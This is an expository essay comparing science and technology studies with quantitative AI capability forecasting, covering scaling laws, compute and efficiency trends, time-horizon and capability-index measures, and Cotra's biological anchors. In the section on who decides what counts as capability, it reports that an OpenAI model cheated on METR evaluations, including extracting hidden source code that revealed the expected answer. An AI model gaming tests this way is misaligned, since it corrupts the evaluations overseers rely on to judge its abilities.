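# What science and technology studies gets right and wrong about forecasting AI capabilities

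## What does each side believe drives technology?

AI capability forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. People who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from these systems, do a good deal of it because the precautions worth taking depend on how soon powerful systems arrive. Many of them extend measured trends in how much computing power developers use, how efficient their algorithms are, and how well the systems score on tests.

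Science and technology studies (STS) is an academic field that grew out of sociology, history and philosophy in the 1960s and 1970s. STS scholars study how people make, use and come to trust scientific knowledge and technology. They tend to be wary of trend lines that leave people out. They think institutions, interests and shared expectations shape technologies, so a forecast that omits these omits the causes. Forecasters caricature STS scholars as people who explain everything only after it has happened, while STS scholars caricature forecasters as technological determinists.

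### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts to it. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern argument to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produced feudal lords and the steam-mill produced industrial capitalists. Few people now call themselves determinists, and the term is mostly used to criticize other people's views.

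MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, the opening chapter of their anthology on the social shaping of technology, split the view into two independent claims. The first is that new technology changes how people live together. Their example is the historian Lynn White's account of the stirrup, which lets a rider strike hard without falling off. Such cavalry needs armour, warhorses and long training, so in White's telling the Franks reorganised their society around a landed warrior class that could pay for it. MacKenzie and Wajcman prefer White's question to his answer. The stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest, so something else must have contributed to the change among the Franks. They think the first claim is at best an oversimplification if read as simple cause and effect, though it contains some truth.

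MacKenzie and Wajcman reject the other claim, that technology changes on its own and affects society from outside. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had defended something close to it in 1922, citing the many inventions that several people had made independently. They thought that once the parts of an invention exist, someone will combine them, so the steamboat was inevitable once there were boats and steam engines. MacKenzie and Wajcman answer that inventions which look identical often prove importantly different when examined closely. That is a fair answer for a historian who cares which kind of steamboat was built, but a weaker one against someone who only wants to know whether there will be steamboats, and roughly when.

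### Social shaping

MacKenzie and Wajcman's own position is called social shaping. They argue that social and economic choices affect a technology's internal design as well as its uses.

Thomas Edison's light bulb is probably their best case. Edison was designing a whole system of generators, wires and lamps, and it had to supply light at least as cheaply as gas did. Copper for the wires was a crucial cost. Thinner wires would use less copper, but they waste power as heat unless the current is small. Ohm's and Joule's laws implied that a high-resistance filament would solve this problem. A filament's power equals the current squared times its resistance, so a filament with four times the resistance needs only half the current for the same power. At half the current, a wire with a quarter of the copper wastes no more power than before. Edison therefore looked for a high-resistance filament,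 and found one by trial and error. The price of gas influenced the bulb's design, but through two physical laws that nobody negotiated. MacKenzie and Wajcman accept this. They preferred the word "shaping" to "construction" partly because they did not want readers to think that technology had no basis in physical reality.

A step that looks natural to engineers in one country may not look natural in another. The German chemical firm I. G. Farben and its predecessors combined chemicals with hydrogen at high pressure to make ammonia, then wood alcohol, then gasoline from coal. The American firm Du Pont adopted synthetic processes for ammonia and wood alcohol but did not go on to gasoline. The move to gasoline looked obvious in Germany because the state wanted fuel it would not have to import in wartime.

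Accidents of history can also stick. The economist Brian Arthur pointed out that technologies improve by being in use: people find the faults, engineers fix them, and an early lead, won for whatever reason, can grow into a real superiority. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout originally kept typewriter keys from jamming. (MacKenzie and Wajcman accept an objection from two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, that the evidence for any better layout is at best ambiguous.)

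### The bicycle

Pinch and Bijker (1984) go further in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, arguing that groups of people settle even the question of whether a machine works. They developed this approach, called the social construction of technology, using the bicycle as their case.

The standard bicycle of the 1870s was the high-wheeled Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing. By 1898 the standard was the "safety", which had low wheels, a chain drive to the rear wheel, a diamond frame and air tyres. The traditional history describes a direct progression from one to the other and treats a few other designs as amusing oddities. Pinch and Bijker object that nobody at the time could see this progression. Manufacturers sold some of the oddities, while Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879, which had the rear chain drive and looks in hindsight like the safety's ancestor, failed commercially.

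To explain why some bicycle designs survived and others died out, Pinch and Bijker start with relevant social groups, which are sets of people, organised or not, who share a meaning for the machine. Young men with money and nerve rode the Ordinary, a high-wheeled bicycle, and saw it as a machine for sport. Women were a separate group because propriety kept them off high wheels and on tricycles. Anti-cyclists, who threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels, were also a relevant group because the bicycle had a meaning for them even though they didn't ride it.

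Interpretative flexibility means that one object can be a different machine to different groups, and that these differences shape its design. The Ordinary's pedals turned its front wheel directly, so a rider already pedalling as fast as possible could gain speed only with a bigger wheel. At sixty turns a minute, a 40-inch wheel does about 11.5 kilometres an hour and a 56-inch wheel about 16. Sporting riders pushed the design towards bigger wheels, and the Rudge Ordinary of 1892 had a 56-inch one. Women and older men saw the same machine as one that would throw them over the handlebars when it hit a brick. This concern led designers to lower the front wheel and move the saddle back.

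The argument over a design ends in closure, when the groups stop seeing a problem and the design settles. Sometimes a seller just announces that the problem is gone, which Pinch and Bijker call rhetorical closure. One advertisement promised "almost absolute safety" on the Facile, a bicycle that still carried its rider high up and well forward.

Dunlop and other advocates of the air tyre offered it as a cure for vibration, which riders of high-wheelers did not consider a problem. The public found the tyre hilarious, and most engineers thought it a monstrosity. One reviewer of the Stanley Exhibition of Cycles, who admitted he had never tried the tyres, expected them to leak air and slip on mud, and thought their looks alone would keep them out of general use. When air tyres were first fitted to a racing bicycle, the crowd laughed until it saw how fast the bicycle went. Before long no serious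 racer would compete on anything else. The tyre won over sportsmen and the public as a way to go faster, after failing to persuade either group as a cure for vibration. Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition of the problem.

A forecaster can learn from the reviewer in this story, who judged the tyre against the wrong problem. But the story can also be read as evidence against Pinch and Bijker's view, because the laughter stopped when the tyre proved faster. They rightly point out that a race track is only one kind of test and that nobody was obliged to care most about speed. Still, many riders did care about speed, and they had no say in which tyre was faster. Pinch and Bijker also leave out how the engineers came round, calling it another story, but the tyre's physical performance would probably matter most there.

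### Symmetry, and why it gives no dates

The bicycle study is based on the sociologist David Bloor's symmetry principle, the rule that true and false beliefs should be explained by the same kinds of cause. For example, some physicists once believed in N-rays, which do not exist, and others believed in X-rays, which do. A sociologist following the rule would ask the same questions about both groups, such as how they had trained, which instruments they used and whose word they took, rather than attribute the belief in X-rays to nature and the belief in N-rays to wishful thinking. Applied to technology, the rule forbids explaining a machine's success by the fact that it worked.

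Scholars disagree about how much this excludes. Pinch and Bijker look for the causes of belief in the social world rather than the natural one. MacKenzie and Wajcman read Bloor as wanting material, psychological and social causes in the explanation of all knowledge, true or false. They similarly argue that we need to explain why a machine works, and that the material world is part of the explanation.

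The symmetry principle is valuable to historians because it stops them from treating the winner as destined to win and helps them recover the losers' reasons. It is awkward for forecasters, who need to find what separates the designs that will succeed from those that will fail, because it directs attention to the kinds of cause they have in common. The ideas of social groups, flexibility and closure also don't imply how long closure will take. Pinch and Bijker describe the invention of the safety bicycle as a nineteen-year process, from 1879 to 1898, but they could count the years only because they knew how it ended.

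The same paper discusses a dispute that was still unresolved when Pinch and Bijker wrote it. In 1975 the physicist Henry Hill made measurements that seemed to show the Sun oscillating at certain frequencies. By 1978 six groups had looked for the oscillations and found none. Hill defended his result by attacking the theoretical assumptions that made the experiments comparable. Pinch and Bijker show convincingly how he could keep defending it, but they do not try to say for how long. They call their model primarily heuristic, a way of bringing out what matters in a case, and never offered it as a method of prediction.

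A different gap may matter more in practice. Researchers in this tradition identify the relevant groups by looking at who appears in the historical record. This method works badly for people whom others shut out, and it tends to miss larger forces. A later review, *The Social Construction of Technology*, found only limited scholarship on structural factors and borrowed concepts from organisational sociology and political economy to address them. Forecasters would most want to learn from STS about structural factors such as money, law and the structure of markets.

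### Co-production, expectations and imaginaries

Sheila Jasanoff, an STS scholar at Harvard, developed the idea of co-production, in which knowledge of the world and the institutions that govern it form together and support each other. In drug regulation, for example, clinical trials produce the kind of facts a regulator can act on, the regulator's authority rests on such facts, and its demands give companies a reason to run more trials. It is hard to say whether the trials or the regulator's authority came first. MacKenzie and Wajcman reached a similar view by criticising their own earlier work. The first edition of their anthology, in 1985, had mostly treated society as acting on artefacts, but by 1999 they thought it was a mistake to picture society and technology as separate spheres at all.

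Two further lines of STS work deal directly with the future. The sociology of expectations, which Harro van Lente and others developed from the 1990s, studies the effects of promises about technology. A promise attracts money and staff, the people who took the money have to deliver, and what began as a hope becomes a requirement. Sociotechnical imaginaries, a concept from Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, are visions of a desirable future that a society shares and builds its institutions around. They first compared nuclear power in the United States, where the state was seen as the guardian of a dangerous technology, with nuclear power in South Korea, where it stood for national development. An AI forecast is also a public expectation, so it may change what it describes, an effect called performativity.

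### The forecasters' case

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives a critical outsider's portrait of the people who expect AI to transform society. Some of these people sound like determinists. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that a technological "singularity", a point beyond which human life would change past recognition, was more certain than the technical process that would lead to it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil generalized from microchips to a law of accelerating returns that runs from the Big Bang onwards. The historian Henry Adams had made a similar argument in the 1900s. He extended the measured doubling rate of coal extraction into a law for the progress of thought, and predicted that the curve would go vertical by 2025.

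Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute over AI's future is fundamentally a philosophical disagreement about history. That describes Adams and Kurzweil well, but it is less accurate for forecasters who offer no theory of history, and those forecasters have the better case.

The argument for extrapolation is roughly that some measured quantities have grown so regularly that one can extend them without knowing why they grow. In AI, forecasters usually extend the computing power that developers use for training and the scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data or computing power. Such a trend already includes the effects of social causes, much as a country's birth rate reflects thousands of private decisions, and a demographer can project the birth rate without interviewing the parents. The argument also draws on Kurzweil's more modest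 idea that any single technology levels off in an S-shaped curve, but engineers then move to the next one, so growth can continue across the series.

If a quantity doubles every *d* years, it grows *M*-fold in *d* × log₂*M* years. A thousandfold increase therefore takes about ten doublings, or ten years if *d* is one year. If the forecaster has misjudged the goal and it requires a ten-thousandfold increase, that adds 3.3 doublings, and the date slips from ten years away to a little over thirteen. Under steady exponential growth, even a large error in the target moves the date fairly little, but an error in *d* changes it proportionally. If the doubling time is two years instead of one, the original ten years become twenty.

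STS itself offers a reason to expect *d* to hold steady. MacKenzie and Wajcman argue that technical change feels compelling because technology is part of society. Firms in a competitive market must keep changing to survive, and war and rivalry between states also drive technical change. By 1993, Vinge also counted the desire for competitive advantage among the forces that would bring about the singularity. So a forecaster can accept that society drives technology and still extrapolate, as long as the social causes are stable.

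A trend can't show whether its causes will stay stable. Competition, for example, is a social arrangement that can vary. Soviet plant managers earned rewards by meeting short-run quantity targets, and introducing a major new product put those rewards at risk. Reforms in 1965 tied pay more closely to profit, but planners still set prices, so old products with falling costs became the most profitable and innovation slowed. The more careful forecasters allow for the possibility that trends will not continue. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Fisher and Severini place in the cautious wing, said a radical technological transformation of humanity depended on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He thought both likely but neither guaranteed.

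### Three questions and two claims

A lot of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: what AI systems will be able to do, how people will use them, and what will happen as a result.

A system that reviews contracts raises separate questions about capability, use and effects. Capability means what a system can do when someone tests it, such as whether it catches as many bad clauses as an experienced lawyer. Use is whether law firms hand the work over to it, which depends on liability, insurers, clients and habit. The spread of that use through the profession is called diffusion. Effects are what happens as a result, such as whether junior lawyers lose their jobs or clients ask for many more contracts.

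The STS position is strong on how technology is used and what effects it has. Nelson (2026), in *Field Theory*, writes that even powerful new technologies "do not determine their own applications or outcomes", and cites work by economists who hold that AI's effects on labour and inequality depend on how people design and deploy it. Accepting this does not require giving up any capability forecast. Evidence about capabilities, use or effects is not automatically evidence about the other two. A forecaster may be right about what a system can do and very wrong about wages, and hospitals may be slow to adopt a tool that works. The three are still connected, because revenue from today's users helps to pay for future systems, so slow diffusion could eventually slow progress in capability.

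STS arguments make either a weak or a strong claim about capability, and people often confuse the two. The weak claim is that institutions affect the pace and direction of progress. In the notation above, *d* depends on funding, law and rivalry, and so does the choice of which quantity to double. The strong claim is that there is no trend apart from institutions. On this view, the trend exists because organisations agreed on what to measure and worked to keep it rising, and it would end if they stopped.

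Edison's filament, Farben's gasoline and the Soviet reforms all support the weak claim. Few forecasters would deny it if pressed, although one who simply extends a trend line leaves it out of the calculation. The strong claim needs a case in which an agreement produced the regularity itself. The bicycle cannot provide one, because Pinch and Bijker had no growth curve to explain. Extrapolation would still be of some use if the strong claim were true. A trend that firms deliberately maintain might well be steadier than one that nobody maintains, and the forecaster would then have to judge how long the firms can keep it going.

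## How is an AI capability forecast built from scaling trends?

A full forecast takes five calculations. The forecaster projects how much computing power developers will use to train a model, multiplies that by the expected gain from better algorithms, estimates how well the resulting model will predict text, converts that into a measure of capability, and finds when the measure will reach a chosen level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) calls such forecasts compute-centric models. Their central estimates now put artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, in the 2030s.

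Each calculation treats some human decision, such as how much to invest or what to publish, as a constant.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated it as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that the model trains on. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

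To project *C*, forecasters multiply the growth rates of company spending, operations per dollar, and training run length. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at an older forecast, uses figures from the research group Epoch AI that multiply to 3.6-fold growth in compute a year, or tenfold about every 22 months.

People decide all three. Investors choose whether to keep raising their spending, chip makers choose how much capacity to build and what to charge, and managers choose how long to reserve chips that could be used to serve customers. A forecaster who uses 3.6 assumes that people will keep making these decisions as they have so far.

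Secrecy makes even the starting level uncertain. In a rare disclosure in December 2026, Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's Claude models had usually been too high (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). He added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, says that this count covers later stages of training as well as the first. A reply there pointed out that the very largest models could still have used more, since the figure applies only to "most" models.

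### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches that level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by efficiency, so a developer with 3.6 times the physical compute and methods that are twice as efficient has 7.2 times the effective compute.

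Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made an early measurement of gains in training efficiency in 2020 by retraining well-known image-recognition models. The best model of 2019 matched the performance of AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, with about 44 times less compute, which means the compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

For language models, one of the largest efficiency gains came in 2017 and 2018, when developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. This complicates the method, which multiplies compute by efficiency and so assumes that an improvement raises efficiency by the same factor at every scale.

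An efficiency trend also depends on research effort, and both the number of researchers and the supply of chips for their experiments grew while forecasters were measuring the trend. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) accounts for this by making algorithmic progress depend on investment in compute, so the two can slow together. The trend also depends on whether companies share their methods. Every competitor could use the Transformer because Google published it, but a company that found something comparable today might keep it secret.

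### From compute to loss

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of six means the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among six equally likely tokens.

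Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on text from the web. They found that when a developer divides the compute well between model size and data, loss follows a power law:

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050

The constant *C*₀ is about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations for the text they used. Putting in GPT-3's compute gives a loss of about 1.76, or a perplexity of 5.8. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, which lowers it to 1.57, or a perplexity of 4.8. Every further tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same 11%. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much.

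The law also came with advice on how to spend a larger budget. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that someone with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times more data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that size and data should instead grow at about the same rate, by roughly 3.2 times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher and used about as much training compute. Epoch AI now scores Chinchilla at 111 on its capability index and Gopher at 104. The DeepMind team also added a floor to the formula, since some of the unpredictability in text would remain however large the model. (Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that their curve must flatten eventually.)

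*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted partly because it made little difference until training runs became huge. Meanwhile, the whole field was fitting curves to models it had trained somewhat inefficiently. A scaling law describes how loss responds to compute under the training methods in use, and its constants can change when those methods improve.

The law doesn't relate loss to calendar time, either. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports measurements of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of test data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the trend in January 2026 would have been badly wrong, despite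 having more than three years of fairly regular data.

### From loss to capability

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks loss is key to understanding progress, because most other techniques use abilities that a model acquired by learning to predict. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that further transformative capabilities should come at about 0.68 to 0.70.

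But two models with the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in what they can do. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. Loss is therefore a poor guide to capability when companies change how much effort they put into the later stages. Many forecasters skip loss and relate compute directly to a measure of capability.

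They now mostly use two such measures. The first comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve:

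probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person took, β sets how steep the curve is, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the part in brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, though the model may need only minutes.

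The other measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. A single benchmark separates models only within a narrow range, since weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by giving each model a capability *C*ₘ and each benchmark a difficulty *D*ᵦ and a slope α:

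score = σ(α × (*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ))

With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit above it scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then had a computer search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change the predicted scores, so they had to set a zero point, and they used the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark. Epoch AI rescales the published version so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One original unit is about 24 points on that scale.

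Ho and colleagues also found that a model's capability predicts its time horizon fairly well:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × *C*ₘ − 4.58)

They estimate that the best models have been gaining about 0.55 units a year. By this formula, that gain multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, so it doubles about every four months.

Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot describe a model, although the index assumes it can. Claude models do better than their index scores predict on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The single number still predicts most scores well, which is a decent reason to use it, but that number depends on which benchmarks people have built and chosen to include.

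### The acceleration of 2024

Progress sped up in 2024 on both measures. Epoch AI found that ECI began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and get much of their ability from reinforcement learning.

The April date looks too early for this explanation, since OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September. Ho and colleagues found the same break in April, with the rate rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but their method isn't very reliable, because it found an acceleration 38% of the time in invented data that had none.

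Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides better evidence by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each one predicted later data. On ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times steeper.

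A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of test. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might not show a real change. Still, the three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

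In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that an industry-wide trend line conceals differences between companies. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. If so, the date of a break in the trend depends partly on when a particular company adopts a technique, and anyone who extends the industry's line is assuming that the next such decision will come on schedule.

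### How fast does efficiency grow?

With a capability scale, forecasters can measure algorithmic progress in general-purpose models and not only in image recognition. Ho and colleagues write a model's capability as

*C*ₘ = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is training compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They first estimate *k*, the value of extra compute, from families of models that share the same methods and differ mainly in size. The average is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, or some nine points of ECI. Whatever compute can't explain they credit to *b*, which has risen by 0.297 a year among frontier models. A developer can reach the same capability a year later with exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, times less compute.

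Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three families of models, all versions of Meta's LLaMA. Estimated separately, the three families give efficiency gains of 5, 4 and 20 times a year. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 to 50 times a year. A central estimate for the whole industry therefore depends on what Meta, an unusually open company, chose to disclose.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) arrived at much higher figures. It tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of several capability levels, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median fall across levels was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The author was cautious about both figures and expected a fall of roughly 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

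The two estimates differ mainly because the analyses measure different things. Ho and colleagues tried to measure how much algorithmic improvements help a company that is setting a new record. The catch-up analysis measured how much more efficiently others can match an existing record. Followers know that the goal is reachable, can copy published methods, and can train on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models. The first model to reach a level may also have been inefficient, which would make every later model look efficient by comparison. An older estimate of threefold a year is lower than both, but it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, from 2012 to 2023.

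Sixfold is the better choice for forecasting when frontier models will reach a capability. The catch-up figures are more useful for predicting when a smaller company will match today's best models.

Kaplan's statement about compute matters for these estimates because most of them rely on outsiders' guesses about *F*. If the guesses were too high by the same factor every year, the estimated growth in efficiency would be unaffected. But if outsiders guessed correctly one year and three times too high the next, they would calculate a sixfold gain in efficiency when the true gain was 18-fold. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, although compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

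### From capability to a date

If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and efficiency grows sixfold, effective compute grows 3.6 × 6 = 21.6-fold. In Ho and colleagues' formula, the extra compute adds 0.168 × ln 3.6 = 0.22 units of capability a year and better algorithms add 0.30. The total is close to the 0.55 units a year that they observed, with algorithms contributing almost 60% of it. (This isn't an independent check, because the sixfold figure comes from the same capability scores.)

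Suppose a forecaster believes AGI will take 10,000 times the effective compute of today's best model. The wait is then ln 10,000 / ln 21.6, or 3.0 years. The table keeps growth in physical compute at 3.6-fold and changes only the efficiency.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to a 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6× | 7.2 |
| 1.3× | 4.7× | 6.0 |
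| 3× | 10.8× | 3.9 |
| 6× | 21.6× | 3.0 |
| 16× | 57.6× | 2.3 |
| 60× | 216× | 1.7 |

The last two rows show what happens if someone takes a catch-up rate and applies it to the frontier by mistake.

Ho and colleagues instead extended their capability trend directly and projected a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. This avoids guessing at compute and efficiency separately, but the forecaster can't adjust the date if one of them changes. They acknowledge that the projection could be too high if compute growth slows, or too low if AI systems speed up AI research.

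### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report is a well-known forecast of this kind. Cotra used comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute AGI would take. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains how one anchor, the human brain, is converted into training compute. A model that performs as much computation as a brain might have about 10¹⁵ parameters, and training it would take about *H* × 10³⁰ operations. *H* depends on how long the model must wait to learn whether an action worked, which might be a second for a slot machine and ten years for founding a company. Another anchor was the computation done by all animal brains throughout evolution, about 10⁴⁵ operations. Cotra combined several anchors into a weighted average, and the forecast centred on the 2050s.

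That now looks about twenty years too late. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error to Cotra's estimate that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. She was roughly right about spending and the price of computation, but she expected algorithms to improve only 1.3-fold a year, and they improved about threefold.

A simplified calculation reproduces the effect. The gap between GPT-3 and AGI in Cotra's model was a factor of about a trillion. At 3.6-fold growth a year, closing it takes 22 years. If the annual rate of algorithmic progress rises from 1.3-fold to 3-fold and nothing else changes, it takes 13 years. Correcting the growth in physical compute as well shortens this by only about one more year. In 2025 John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, and its median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

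Critics at the time mostly attacked the anchors, but the forecast date depends much more on the growth rate than on the target they set. Astral Codex Ten notes that the date would barely have moved if Cotra had kept only the brain anchor, with a horizon of hours to days.

Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, and lowered their rate of progress because general systems seemed harder to improve than narrow ones. Marius Hobbhahn later argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for such quantities. The model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the one many forecasters now favour.

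A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten proposed a more sociological explanation, that perhaps social pressure had more or less settled the answer in advance. If Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, the commenter suggested, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replied that Cotra had little choice about the rate because only one suitable study existed. The commenter answered that she had other numbers to adjust, since she listed about five changes when she later shortened her forecast, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. The commenter also conceded that the theory is worryingly hard to disprove.

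The arithmetic supports Alexander on the parameter itself. Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months equals a 1.7-fold gain a year. If Cotra had used that figure without lowering it, the simplified calculation would have given 18 years instead of 22, so most of the error was already in their study.

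## Who decides what counts as an AI capability?

METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index both depend on people choosing tasks and deciding what counts as success on each one. STS scholars argue that these choices help produce the resulting trends in AI capability, and that the trends therefore partly reflect what people agreed to measure.

In June 2026, METR's estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how it scored cheating (METR 2026). The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR trusted none of these figures. It judged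 that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may be sensible in a safety assessment, but a forecaster can't then treat the judgement as new evidence for the trend.

Refusals raise a similar problem. Anthropic's safety system blocked some prompts that evaluators sent to Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators could score a blocked task as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, attempt it.

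When a model nears the top of a test, a single task can change the estimate of its abilities. The journalist Timothy Lee reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR could only narrow Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon to between 5 and 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. Harder tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

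More money and more careful testing could reduce all of these problems. Measurement also influences what researchers build, which is harder to address.

### Benchmarks and monoculture

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) studied how AI researchers came to measure progress with benchmarks. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and read archives going back to the field's early decades. They also analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. They used keywords for five approaches to AI to estimate how fast researchers published on each and when that rate changed.

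Early AI researchers couldn't agree on what they were trying to build. After the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, usually taken as the start of AI research, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to imitate human thinking. John McCarthy favored formal logic, and Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt preferred networks of artificial neurons. Nobody could settle the matter, partly because computers were too weak for more than toy problems. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for much of this work with few conditions. By one account, its managers lacked the expertise to assess the projects, so they watched the speakers for sweat and nervousness.

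In 1985, with little money to spend on speech recognition, the DARPA manager Allen Sears proposed a competition. DARPA would choose the task and the data, and the entrant with the highest accuracy on unseen examples would win the grant. All entrants had to share their methods. The first contest, in 1987, matched a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University against a statistical model from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly, which surprised everyone involved, and won decisively the next year.

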